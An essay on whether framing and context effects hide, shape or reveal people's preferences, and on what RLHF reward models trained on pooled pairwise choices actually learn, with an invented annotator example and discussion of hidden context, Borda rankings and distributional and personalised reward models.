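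Savage then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets would decide the prizes. In each choice, 89 of the tickets would pay the same whichever option he took, so he ignored them. That left a choice between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. He preferred the certain sum, changed his answer to the second problem to match, and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had brought in a third choice and trusted his inclination there more than in the other two. They don't object to this, but see no reason to think it led him to the uniquely correct answer.

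Leila could similarly decide that the wording shouldn't affect her choice, since the same people live and die under both descriptions. This is a value judgement too, though one that few people would reject. It gives her a reason to choose the same programme under both wordings, but no reason to favour either programme. She could also decide that nobody should gamble with lives that are certain to be saved, and treat "saved" as the wording that brings out what matters. Someone else could treat "die" that way without getting any fact wrong.

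Sometimes one person has to choose for another before anyone knows whether the other has a hidden preference. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor who must pick a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose fitting prospect theory to such answers and then removing the effects that count as biases under their preferred theory of rational choice, which would give the doctor a consistent ranking. Infante and colleagues compare this to an economist whose model assumes that every job seeker has one home, and who must assign an address to people with two homes or none. They don't object to the doctor using the ranking, as long as she doesn't claim that the patient had those preferences all along.

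## Telling a hidden preference from a missing one

Anyone who claims that a frame hid a preference can protect the claim from all evidence. Suppose a researcher says that Leila prefers the sure programme but that the word "die" hides this. A colleague finds a wording without that word, and Leila takes the gamble again. The researcher replies that the new wording hides her preference too. If she still takes the gamble after an hour's thought, the researcher can say that perhaps tiredness hid it. Similarly, someone could insist that a concrete block is fragile and that undiscovered masks keep it from breaking.

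Tversky and Simonson's equation, V(x, S) = v(x) + θg(x, S), which splits the value behind a choice into a stable part and the context's contribution, makes the problem easy to see. They wrote it for sets of options, but we can let S include the wording as well. Whatever V turns out to be, we can pick any stable values we like and call the remainder the context's contribution:

θg(x, S) = V(x, S) − v(x)

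All of Leila's answers fit a higher stable value for the sure programme, provided the context favoured the gamble under "die". They also fit a higher stable value for the gamble, provided the context favoured the sure programme under "saved". We learn something about her from the equation only if we estimate the context's contribution from other choices and then use that estimate to predict this one.

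Claims about masks need the same treatment. We believe that packing protects a fragile glass because we know what packing does to other glasses, and because we can remove the packing and see what happens.

### What each reading rules out

If a frame hid Leila's preference for the sure programme, she should choose that programme once the frame is removed and nothing else about her has changed. If she still takes the gamble, the claim that this frame hid her preference is false. The researcher can suggest that something else is hiding the preference, but that new claim needs its own test. If several such claims fail, someone who never assumed the preference will have predicted her choices just as well, and we no longer have a reason to believe in it.

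If Leila has no preference and puts her answer together by whatever method the question suggests, questions that suggest different methods should often lead her to different answers. Steady answers can therefore count against the claim that she has no preference, though changed answers can't refute it. Suppose she favours the same programme whether she is choosing between the programmes, dividing a budget between them or advising a friend about them. This is evidence that she already had a preference, especially if some of those procedures usually push people the other way.

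A researcher who claims that a person's preferences are context-relative has to describe the relevant kinds of context before seeing the results. The person's answers should then be steady within each kind. If her answers vary as much among five wordings about deaths as they do between wordings about deaths and wordings about survivors, she doesn't have one stable preference for each kind. It also counts against the claim if she sees both versions of the question, says she misread one, and gives the same answer to both from then on.

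### One answer from each person

Many framing experiments can't test these claims for any individual, because each participant sees only one version. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* (Lee, Mazar and Morewedge, 2026) reports 22 studies of context effects, and its main experiments have this design. In one, people in the United Kingdom chose between a five-star restaurant 25 minutes' drive away and a four-star restaurant 15 minutes away. Of those offered only these two, 33% chose the four-star restaurant. When the list also included a decoy, a one-star restaurant 15 minutes away, 63% did.

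As in the disease problem, these percentages don't show how many people the decoy affected. If everyone had a fixed answer to each version, the decoy changed the answers of at least 30% of people and perhaps as many as 96%. The higher figure would mean that 63% switched to the nearer restaurant and 33% switched away from it. If nobody had a fixed answer, the decoy may only have raised each person's chance of choosing the nearer one.

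A small difference between groups can be just as misleading. In one of the apartment experiments, 44% of people who named prices put the higher price on a particular apartment when there was no decoy, and 39% did when there was one. Yet the decoy could have changed which apartment up to 83% of people priced higher, because changes in opposite directions would nearly cancel out.

To learn about one person, a researcher has to give her both versions of the question, preferably many times. But she may remember her earlier answer or try to look consistent, so it helps to separate the questions with time and unrelated tasks.

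### A highlighted reply

This invented example shows how much we could learn from one person's choices. Nadia reads pairs of replies to people with computer problems and picks the better one. In each pair, reply A gives every step of the solution and reply B leaves one out, and they swap sides of the screen at random. She picks A 80% of the time on a plain screen, but only 30% of the time when B has a yellow background.

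She also judges pairs of equally good replies. On a plain screen, she picks each reply in a pair about half the time. When one reply has the yellow background, she picks it 70% of the time.

Suppose that highlighting only adds a pull towards the highlighted reply, and that the pull is equally strong in every pair. On a plain screen, the odds that Nadia picks A are 80 to 20, or 4. For equally good replies, the odds that she picks the highlighted one are 70 to 30, or 7/3. A common model of choice adds up influences on the logarithm of the odds, which amounts to multiplying or dividing the odds themselves. When B is highlighted, the odds of A should therefore be:

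4 ÷ (7/3) = 12/7 ≈ 1.71

That is a probability of 12/19, or about 63%. The highlighting would make Nadia less consistent, but she would still usually pick A.

Instead, she picks A 30% of the time, the same rate at which she picks the plain reply when the two are equally good. The missing step strongly affects her choice on a plain screen but seems not to affect it on the highlighted one. In 20 highlighted pairs, we would expect her to pick A about 13 times if highlighting only added its usual effect, and about 6 times if content had stopped mattering. We would want more than 20 pairs, since chance could obscure the difference.

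The 30% could also arise if the replies in these pairs are longer than the equally good ones and Nadia relies more on highlighting when there is more to read. Content could then still influence her, but highlighting would influence her more. We can check this by highlighting A instead. The table shows the percentage of the time she would pick A under each explanation.

| Explanation | B highlighted | Neither highlighted | A highlighted |
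|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting adds its usual pull | 63% | 80% | 90% |
| Content stops mattering when a reply is highlighted | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| Highlighting pulls harder in these pairs, and content still matters | 30% | 80% | 97% |

Suppose Nadia picks A 70% of the time when it is highlighted. Then her choices on highlighted screens follow the background, and we can't learn from them which reply she prefers. Her case is easier than Leila's because Leila responds to the content of the programmes under both wordings, and her responses conflict. Nadia responds to the difference between the replies only on plain screens, so she shows no opposite preference on highlighted ones.

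We could test this further by removing the highlighting from pairs in which she has just picked B and asking her to choose again. If the highlighting only blocked her preference, she should go back to picking A about 80% of the time. If she picks B more often than she does in pairs she has only seen without highlighting, the highlighted screen may have changed what she prefers, or she may want to stand by her answer. The second explanation would be less likely if she still did this a week later, without being shown what she had picked.

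Repeating the same plain pairs would show whether Nadia's 80% comes from fixed choices or from wavering. She may always pick A in four-fifths of the pairs and always pick B in the rest, where the missing step is trivial, or she may have a 0.8 chance of picking A each time she sees any pair. Her two answers to a repeated pair would always match in the first case, but only 68% of the time in the second (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). We can't use repetition to distinguish a hidden preference from a context-relative one, since we would expect steady behaviour on each kind of screen either way.

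We could also improve B by adding the missing step. On a plain screen, A's share should then fall from 80% to about 50%. If it doesn't, Nadia was probably responding to something else, such as the tone. When B is highlighted, A's share should stay at 30% if content has stopped mattering, but fall to about 10% if content still matters and highlighting has a stronger effect in these pairs. Making B much worse would also be useful. If Nadia rejects a highlighted reply that tells the user to delete the wrong folder, highlighting stops her from responding to small faults but not to serious ones.

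Finally, Nadia may think the yellow background means that an expert has checked the reply. Picking B would then make sense given that belief, and nothing would be masking her preference. The trigger would not have occurred, as with Tony and the restaurant he thought was closed. We could tell her that a computer highlights replies at random. If she understands this and still says she wants to choose the highlighted replies, a context-relative preference becomes more plausible.

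Some preferences can still be missing under these tests. Nadia can't have had a preference between two particular replies before she read them. But if she keeps picking the complete reply on topics that are new to her, she had a taste for complete replies before she read each pair, and we can use it to predict her next choice.

### What a decoy presupposes

Decoy effects are evidence that people bring something stable to a choice, because a decoy works only on people who already want more of whatever it lacks. Kivetz and colleagues extend this argument to the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it is the middle one in the set. People can see it as a compromise only if they already have an order for the qualities it trades off. Similarly, a loss can matter more than an equal gain only to someone who experiences them as a loss and a gain.

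People seem to have such orders. In one of Lee and colleagues' apartment experiments, only 17 of the roughly 400 people offered a decoy chose it.

But people can have a preference about each quality without having one between the original options. Everyone can agree that more stars and shorter drives are better, and still have no view on whether a fifth star is worth ten more minutes in the car. The choice between the two restaurants depends on that question, and the decoy changes people's answers. The argument shows that people have some preferences before they choose, but they could still lack one between the two restaurants.

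The context may also transform stable values rather than add to them, as in some models that Kivetz and colleagues describe. In one, each further gain in value counts for less within the set of options, which makes the middle option more attractive. Nadia's choices fit a more drastic transformation, in which highlighting removes the difference in value between the replies. A model in which highlighting only adds its usual amount to a reply's value can't reproduce this.

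### Leaning towards an option before evaluating it

How long people take to choose can help show how a context affects them. Psychologists often describe quick choices with the diffusion model, in which a person starts at some point between two boundaries, one for each option. As she evaluates the options, she moves towards one boundary or the other, with some random steps, and she chooses when she reaches one. Her starting point represents a predisposition, a leaning she has before she evaluates the options. The average direction and speed of her movement, called the drift, represent her evaluation. A predisposition affects fast choices most, because a slow chooser has had more time to move away from her starting point.

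Desai and Krajbich (2020) used this model in *Decomposing categorical and item-specific preferences using sequential sampling models* to separate several reasons for favouring one side of a screen. In two experiments, with 67 and 89 participants, people rated snacks and then chose between pairs of them. Desai and Krajbich randomly made one side the target. In one condition, the target side usually had the better snack. In others, it came with a 25-cent bonus or twice as much food. In another, they only told people that they were testing whether people favour the target side.

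When the better snack was usually on the target side, people developed a predisposition towards that side. The predisposition grew over time when the target side was consistently better, and faded when the two sides were equally attractive. Telling people what the study was about did not produce a predisposition. The bonus and the double helping produced different patterns, which Desai and Krajbich call a stimulus bias and a magnitude bias. A bonus is worth 25 cents whatever the snack is, whereas a double helping is worth more if the snack is better.

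All of these influences make people choose the target side more often, so counting choices alone wouldn't distinguish them. A person who has learned to lean left may take a snack on the left even though she evaluates the one on the right more highly. In that case, we can reasonably say that the leaning hid a preference. But the experiments don't show that the evaluation is independent of context, or that people had it before they saw the pair.

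Critics of the diffusion model object that nobody can observe starting points and drifts directly. *Mouse-Tracking Substantiates the Contributions of Predispositions and Evaluations in Value-Based Choice* addresses this objection with experiments that tracked people's mouse movements as they chose. Their first movements were related to their predispositions, and the whole path to their evaluations. Changing the base rates changed the angle of their first movements. These results make it more plausible that starting points and drifts correspond to something people do.

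We can use the model to ask whether highlighting merely gave Nadia a head start towards B. Let s be her starting point, measured as a fraction of the distance from B's boundary to A's. If her evaluation is the same as on a plain screen, where her odds of picking A are 4, the simplest version of the model implies:

P(A) = (1 − 16<sup>−s</sup>) / (1 − 1/16)

The number 16 is the square of those odds. Starting halfway, at s = 0.5, gives the 80% we observed on the plain screen. When the replies are equally good, there is no drift, so her chance of picking A is s. She picks the plain reply 30% of the time in those pairs, so highlighting B must move her starting point to s = 0.3. With that starting point, the formula gives a 60% chance of picking A.

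Nadia's 30% is far below this, so a head start of the usual size doesn't explain it. Highlighting probably also affected how she evaluated the replies, perhaps by leading her to skim them. A head start would have been a good explanation if she had picked A 60% of the time and had mostly picked B when she answered quickly.

### Supplying what the frame leaves out

Another test is to give people the considerations that a frame may have kept out of mind. James Druckman's *Political Preference Formation* (2004) did this with several framing problems, including the disease problem. Some participants also received the opposite wording, and others discussed the problem in groups whose members had received different wordings. Framing effects were much weaker in both cases than when people read one wording and answered alone. One wording may therefore have hidden a preference that the other helped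 to bring out. But people can also form a preference while comparing wordings or listening to others.

Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, tried a gentler intervention. They asked 68 students to choose between a comfortable backpack and a cheaper one. The pages showed clouds, to suggest comfort, or dollar bills, to suggest price. Among students with no special preparation, 46.7% of those who saw dollar bills chose the cheaper backpack, compared with 11.1% of those who saw clouds.

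The other students first read a list of features that backpacks can have, such as different materials and thicknesses of padding. The list didn't include which features the two backpacks had. Of these students, only 7.1% chose the cheaper backpack when they saw dollar bills, so the picture no longer made them more likely to choose it. The groups averaged 17 people, so the exact percentages are unreliable. In two further studies, similar lists undermined the effects of a decision frame and a decoy.

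Carlson and Bond treat the preference a person expresses as a combination of her true preference, the effect of irrelevant context, and random noise. They think the list reduces the effect of context and so gives a better estimate of the true preference. But to explain the result, they suggest that people who read the list spontaneously form opinions such as "I like nylon". If a student had no opinion about nylon until she read the list, the list helped create the preference it was supposed to reveal. Carlson and Bond note that researchers disagree about whether people construct preferences or discover them, and the method doesn't depend on which view is right.

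An older study by Wright and Kriewall has the advantage of comparing what people said with what they did much later. It asked high school students about colleges a year before they applied. Some of the students first saw a list of college features, thought about their preferences, and made a practice choice. Their answers predicted their actual applications better than other students' answers did. The exercise therefore led these students to a preference that lasted for a year, though they could have either uncovered it or formed it during the exercise.

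### When prices are steadier than choices

Carlson and Bond propose judging a method of eliciting preferences by whether people give the same answers when irrelevant features of the context change. Lee and colleagues found a method that often does well by this standard, but partly for a reason that casts doubt on the standard. They compared choosing between options with pricing each one, either by the most a person would pay or by the least she would accept. They treated the option she priced higher as the one she preferred.

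The table gives the percentage of people who favoured the named option in each of two contexts.

| Option and change of context | Choosing | Pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Three macarons a week later over two sooner: delivery soon, then in about a year | 43%, then 88% | 76%, then 88% |
| The better of two lotteries, with real money: getting a ticket, then giving one up | 93%, then 58% | 93%, then 90% |
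| The nearer restaurant: without a decoy, then with one | 33%, then 63% | 2%, then 6% |
| The larger apartment with a longer commute: without a decoy, then with one | 51%, then 79% | 82%, then 80% |

Lee and colleagues think pricing reminds people what similar things cost. Someone choosing between two used cars mostly compares them with each other, but someone pricing them also thinks about other cars on the market. Larger apartments usually cost more, so people price a larger apartment higher whatever other options are on the list.

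They tested this explanation by replacing the apartments' size with their distance from a supermarket, which has little effect on rents. The decoy then affected both choices and prices. The share of people who favoured the apartment nearer the supermarket rose from 48% to 64% when they chose, and from 47% to 61% when they named prices, though the rise for prices just missed statistical significance. A larger experiment with 1,601 people produced a similar pattern.

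In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told people that local rents averaged either $1.50 or $3.00 per square foot. The higher figure doubled the median price people would pay for the smaller apartment, from $712.50 to $1,425, but had no significant effect on which apartment they chose.

People can consistently price one option above another because of its market value rather than their own preference. Without a decoy, about half of the choosers took the smaller apartment near work, but only 18% of the people who named prices priced it above the larger one. Some of the others might have preferred to live in the smaller apartment but priced the larger one higher because large apartments are expensive. Their prices would then wrongly suggest a stable preference for the larger apartment.

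Lee and colleagues assume that prices also reflect what people want, and they found that people would pay less than they thought the apartments would rent for. They also asked some people how many hours of community service they would do each month to live in each apartment. The order was steady too, with 74% favouring the larger apartment without a decoy and 70% with one. But Lee and colleagues suggest that people may answer such questions by thinking about market prices and their own wages, so the answers don't separate a person's preference from the market either.

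The lotteries are better evidence of a hidden preference. With real money at stake, one ticket gave an 80% chance of winning $1.50 and a 20% chance of losing 10 cents, for an average gain of $1.18. The other gave a 50% chance of winning 50 cents, for an average gain of 25 cents. Nearly everyone chose the better ticket when choosing one to acquire, and priced it higher whether buying or selling. Yet 42% of people who had to give up one of the tickets gave up the better one. The psychologist Eldar Shafir's earlier work on such choices suggests that the possible loss may have caught people's attention when they were looking for a reason to give up a ticket. Some may also have misread the question and picked the ticket they wanted to keep. Either way, it is hard to believe that so many of them wanted the worse ticket.

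The experiments are less informative about people who had no preference, because Lee and colleagues usually excluded anyone who gave both options the same price. In the macaron experiment, this removed 59 of the 400 participants, all from the half who named prices. In an experiment on home cleaning, they also let choosers say they were indifferent, and the difference between choosing and pricing remained. But people who are unsure which option they prefer may still pick one or name two different prices, so equal prices and stated indifference don't identify everyone who had no preference.

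Lee and colleagues also predicted that prices wouldn't help with the disease problem, because human lives and probabilities aren't closely related to market prices. They asked 203 Americans either to choose a programme or to say what percentage of its budget a government should be willing to pay for each. Overall, 63% favoured the gamble in the version about deaths, compared with 29% in the version about survivors. They found no sign that the effect was weaker for budgets than for choices, though a sample of this size could have missed a modest difference. If most people had a preference between the programmes that choosing hid, asking about budgets didn't reveal it.

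## What a reward model would have to predict

A researcher who can't tell whether Nadia prefers complete replies can say so, but a reward model has to score every reply, so its developers must decide what the scores are supposed to predict. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies, then train a language model to produce replies that score highly.

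### From choices to scores

Most developers fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same request. The right-hand side applies the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, to the difference between them. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The lead is the natural logarithm of the odds. On a plain screen Nadia picks the complete reply, A, 80% of the time, so the odds are 4 to 1 and A's lead is about 1.39. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because only differences count.

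Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Each choice adds a penalty of −log P(chosen over rejected). If the model gives A an 80% chance, the penalty is 0.22 when Nadia picks A and 1.61 when she picks B.

The formula allows inconsistent answers because it predicts probabilities. But it assumes that all the answers come from a single score for each reply, regardless of who is judging or how the screen looks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this means assuming everyone who judges the replies shares one underlying preference mechanism.

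The differences in score also have to add up. If A beats B two-thirds of the time and B beats C two-thirds of the time, the odds are 2 to 1 for each pair, so A must beat C with odds of 4 to 1. Now suppose a man ranks three replies A, B, C on his phone, B, C, A on his laptop and C, A, B on paper, and uses all three equally often. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, so no set of scores fits. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that in such cases training finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the true probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If all three pairs are equally common, the replies get equal scores and the model predicts 50% for every pair, although the man has a definite ranking in each medium.

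### Pooling Nadia's screens

Suppose developers train a reward model on Nadia's choices without recording which screens she saw. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat all her pairs as alike, and suppose that whenever a screen has highlighting, it is on B, the reply with the missing step. (The software might highlight the shorter reply, for instance.) She picks A 80% of the time on plain screens and 30% on highlighted ones. With equal numbers of each, A wins

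0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%

of the time, a lead of about 0.20. If only one screen in five is plain, A wins 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 40% of the time, and trails by about 0.41.

| Screens in the data | A wins | A's lead in score |
|---|---|---|
| All plain | 80% | +1.39 |
| Half plain | 55% | +0.20 |
| One in five plain | 40% | −0.41 |
| All highlighted | 30% | −0.85 |

The ranking flips when fewer than 40% of the screens are plain, even though Nadia hasn't changed. Collecting more choices from the same mix of screens doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the 55% or the 40% more precise.

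Small differences in score can have large effects later. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the formula for the language model that results from ideal training against the scores:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e<sup>β × score</sup>

β sets how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose the language model originally writes replies like A and B equally often, and β is 5. After training, it writes A 2.7 times as often as B if half the screens are plain, but B 7.6 times as often as A if one in five is plain.

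Highlighting A and B equally often would prevent the flip. If content has stopped mattering on highlighted screens, Nadia picks A 70% of the time when A is highlighted and 30% when B is, which averages to 50%. If one screen in five is plain, A would win 56% of the time overall. But A's reward would be only 0.24 higher than B's, so Nadia's preference for complete replies would look much weaker than it is on a plain screen.

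### Four things the scores could predict

Whether any of these models is mistaken depends on what it was meant to predict, and there are at least four possible targets. Below, p<sub>k</sub> is the probability that Nadia picks A in context k, and w<sub>k</sub> is the share of judgements made in that context.

The simplest target is her answers as collected, averaged over contexts:

p = w<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + …

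The data can record choices without their contexts, as long as the choices come from the same mix of contexts as the answers to be predicted. A model that predicts 55% is right if half of Nadia's screens are plain, but becomes wrong if the designers change the software so that most of them are highlighted.

Another target is her answers in each context separately. The score now depends on the context as well as the reply:

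p<sub>k</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A, k) − r(B, k))</sup>)

This puts A ahead by 1.39 on plain screens and behind by 0.85 on highlighted ones. The developers have to record the context of each judgement and collect enough judgements in each context. A model that predicted 70% for plain screens and 40% for highlighted ones would be wrong about both, although it would get the overall 55% right. The context also has to change the two replies' scores by different amounts. If Nadia were more generous in the evening and the model added a point to every evening score, the difference between the two scores would stay the same.

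Developers could also train the model to predict what Nadia would choose under reference conditions. If those are plain screens, the model should predict 80% whatever screen she is looking at. Training it requires choices made on plain screens, or choices made elsewhere and a tested way of converting them into plain-screen choices. The model is wrong if Nadia would choose differently on a plain screen. If plain screens were a poor choice of reference conditions, the developers chose the wrong target, and no measure of the model's accuracy would reveal that.

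This target conflicts with a common test of reward models, which counts how many new choices they predict. Suppose one screen in five is plain. A model that always favours A is right about which reply Nadia would favour on a plain screen, but it matches only 40% of her answers, while a model that always favours B matches 60%. The model that had learned to follow the highlighting would therefore score higher on the test.

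The last target is the whole pattern of her answers across contexts, which is the probability of each combination of answers to the same pair:

P(answer in context 1, answer in context 2, …)

This contains more information than the separate percentages, which don't show how many answers change, as with the restaurants and the decoy. Nadia could switch from A to B on half of the pairs, or from A to B on 70% and from B to A on another 20%, and both cases could give the same percentages. A model could therefore predict both percentages correctly and still be wrong about which of her answers change. To learn the pattern, developers need the same person's answers to the same pairs in several contexts, and she can't just be repeating earlier answers from memory.

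| Target | Function to learn | Data needed | The model is wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as collected | One score per reply | Choices from the right mix of contexts | It misses the overall share in that mix |
| Answers in each context | A score per reply and context | Choices with the context recorded | It misses the share within a context |
| Answers under reference conditions | One score per reply, as judged in those conditions | Choices made there, or a tested conversion | She would choose differently there |
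| The whole pattern | The probability of each combination of answers | One person's answers to the same pairs in several contexts | It misses which answers change together |

If a preference is a disposition, the whole pattern is the closest of the four to what a reward model should capture, provided it extends to contexts nobody has tried. We might expect a model that had learned how Nadia responds to highlighting to predict what she does when a reply has a coloured border instead. The other targets can also be worked out from the pattern, by adding up the combinations for each context and then averaging or selecting, but the pattern can't be recovered from a single average.

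### When there is no preference to predict

Suppose Nadia has no preference between complete and incomplete replies, and her answers depend on whatever catches her eye. A reward model that predicts those answers as collected, in each context, or in their whole pattern still predicts everything it was meant to predict.

The same is true of reference conditions if the developers claim only to predict what she would pick on a plain screen. But they presumably chose plain screens because they think her choices there show what she prefers. If she has no preference, a lead of 1.39 may predict those choices perfectly and still mislead anyone who reads it as the strength of a preference. Equal scores wouldn't show that she has no preference either, because they predict a 50% split, which we would see from someone who is indifferent, someone torn between the options, or someone who has never thought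 about it and answers at random.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) considers an annotator who chooses A in 75% of contexts. It accepts that this can be a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible, if the annotator weighs legitimate considerations differently in different contexts. But someone with no underlying preference, or whose answers follow the wording or order of the options, could also choose A 75% of the time. The usual choice models don't distinguish these cases. Nadia's 55% is an even weaker guide, since it matches neither of the rates at which she actually chooses.

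### Pooling as a vote

The problem with Nadia's screens is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, called hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgements but isn't among the reward model's inputs. It can be the annotator's identity, the criterion she was told to use, or the day of the week. The definition also includes irrationality and random error, so hidden context covers both good and bad reasons for changing an answer.

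They proved that ordinary pooled training ranks outputs by their Borda count. Borda is a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for each rival that a voter ranks below it. Here, an output's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another output:

Borda(A) = average of P(A over B) across all the rivals B

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case where data is unlimited and the model can give each output any score. At the best fit, each output's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, because if the prediction were too low, raising that output's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the output that wins more often must have the higher score. The researchers trace the central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

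With only two outputs, the Borda count just follows the majority of the pooled answers, as in Nadia's case. With more, the result can be stranger. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of user who judge summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
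| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If each type chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. Pooled training therefore ranks it first, even though its average value is 1 and the short and long summaries average about 1.33. The first two types care strongly about length, but each choice counts the same however much the person cares. The arithmetic would be the same if the three rows described one person reading on three occasions.

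The ranking of two replies can also depend on a third. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two types of user disagree about which of two replies is better. Raising the share of a third reply in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, even with unlimited data. The users haven't changed, but the first two replies are now compared with the third more often.

Learning the average value instead may not be possible. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the context of the comparisons is hidden, no method can always recover even the ranking by average value, however many comparisons it has. An average also isn't obviously what we want for Nadia. If we knew A's lead on each kind of screen and averaged them, A would lead by 0.27 with half the screens plain and trail by 0.40 with one in five plain, so this ranking also reverses when the mix of screens changes.

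Hidden context can be harmless if it adds independent random variation with the same distribution to the value of every output, because under mild conditions pooled training then ranks the outputs by their average value. Ordinary wavering may add this kind of variation. But highlighting that always falls on the incomplete reply raises the value of only that kind of reply, so its effect isn't the same for every output.

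### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy was to have the model predict a range of values for each output instead of one score. In one version, each output has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ<sub>A</sub> − μ<sub>B</sub>) / √(s<sub>A</sub>² + s<sub>B</sub>²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns its argument into a probability much as the logistic function does. A wide spread is meant to show that something other than the output affects how people value it.

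They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. When they trained the model on one half at a time, the outputs themselves accounted for an estimated 89% of the variation in value for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they combined the halves without saying which was which, the estimate fell to 53%, which correctly indicated that the model's inputs were missing something.

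The spread can also guide training. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Another version of their method, which predicts a probability for each of several possible values, did so for 13.4% when they ranked answers by the low end of the predicted range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Ranking this way suits their goal of avoiding any answer that looks terrible by one of the criteria. It is less clear that a developer should avoid replies just because Nadia judges them differently on different screens.

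Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) later pointed out, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, that comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spreads, because multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. They prove that two further labels per output are enough, one for whether its value is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a reply's value is above the first 84% of the time and above the second 50% of the time. Its mean must then be 1 and its standard deviation about 1. In their experiments the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so they don't add direct evidence about why a person's answers vary.

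A normal distribution has a single peak, which may be the wrong shape. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) compares predicted distributions with repeated human ratings and finds that disagreement is often clustered or polarised. A model that can represent two peaks would suit a reply that people love on one occasion and dislike on another. But developers couldn't learn from even a perfect distribution that the background colour separates the peaks. The normal version also treats the values of the two replies as independent, although a screen affects both at once. Distributions therefore describe the collected answers in more detail, but they don't give the answers in each context.

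### Several people, or one person several times

Pooled data looks the same whether the variation is between people or within one person. If eight annotators always pick A and two always pick B, A wins 80% of the time, just as it does if a single annotator picks it four times out of five.

The difference affects what the developers should do. When people disagree with each other, each may have a steady preference, and a single score then settles whose tastes prevail. This is why Halpern and colleagues study the problem with the theory of voting. When Nadia's own answers conflict, the developers have no one else's interests to balance against hers, and the question is again whether her preference is hidden, context-relative or missing.

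To separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person, researchers need to know who made each judgement and have some people judge the same pair again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs again after three days and favoured the same reply in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. We would expect this rate if each person had an 80% chance of picking a particular reply each time, though other patterns would also produce it.

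Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, focus on variation within a person. They suggest that long periods of stressful annotation could change which replies an annotator rewards. Their formula gives the annotator a separate probability of choosing A in each state, and the training data contains the average over states, just as it did over Nadia's screens. The effect fades as the data grows if the states vary independently around a stable preference, but not if annotators spend months under the same strain and it pushes their answers in one direction. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but haven't yet measured such a shift in real preference data.

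Many models of disagreement assume that each person behaves the same way in every context. A common one gives every annotator a number for how closely her choices follow the shared scores, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* observes that this number stays fixed across all contexts. Even letting it vary wouldn't explain Nadia's choices. If A has the higher score, making her less reliable moves the rate at which she chooses A from 80% towards 50%, but never to 30%.

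Personalised reward models go further by giving each person different scores. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a version in which everyone shares a small set of basic scoring functions and each person has her own weights:

r<sub>Nadia</sub>(A) = w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub>(A) + w<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub>(A) + …

One function might track completeness and another brevity, although the functions don't always have such clear meanings. Only the weights need fitting for a new person, and earlier work that Freedman cites did this with as few as ten comparisons. Freedman then has the personal models vote on candidate replies under an openly chosen rule, so that pooled training doesn't hide how disagreements are settled. She also proposes refitting the weights to new choices as a society's values change. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also personalizes reward models, but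 it does so by training a shared starting point that can be adjusted with a few of a user's comparisons.

These methods avoid averaging Nadia's choices with other people's, but they still average her own choices across different screens. If one in five of her screens is plain, her personal model will rank the incomplete replies first, and an explicit vote will count that ranking as her view.

### Giving the model the context

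To predict Nadia's answers on each kind of screen, the developers can add the kind of screen to the model's inputs. They also have to let the kind of screen change how much weight the model gives a reply's content, because adding the usual effect of highlighting to the reply's score doesn't reproduce her choices.

*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) builds something like this for robots. A person may not mind a robot working near a stove until the stove is hot. On their account, her preference for safety over efficiency stays the same, but the heat makes closeness to the stove more important. They therefore model a fixed preference separately from the salience of each feature in each context. In tests with simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. The model is close to Dietrich and List's proposal that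 a person can keep one ranking while the context changes which properties she cares about.

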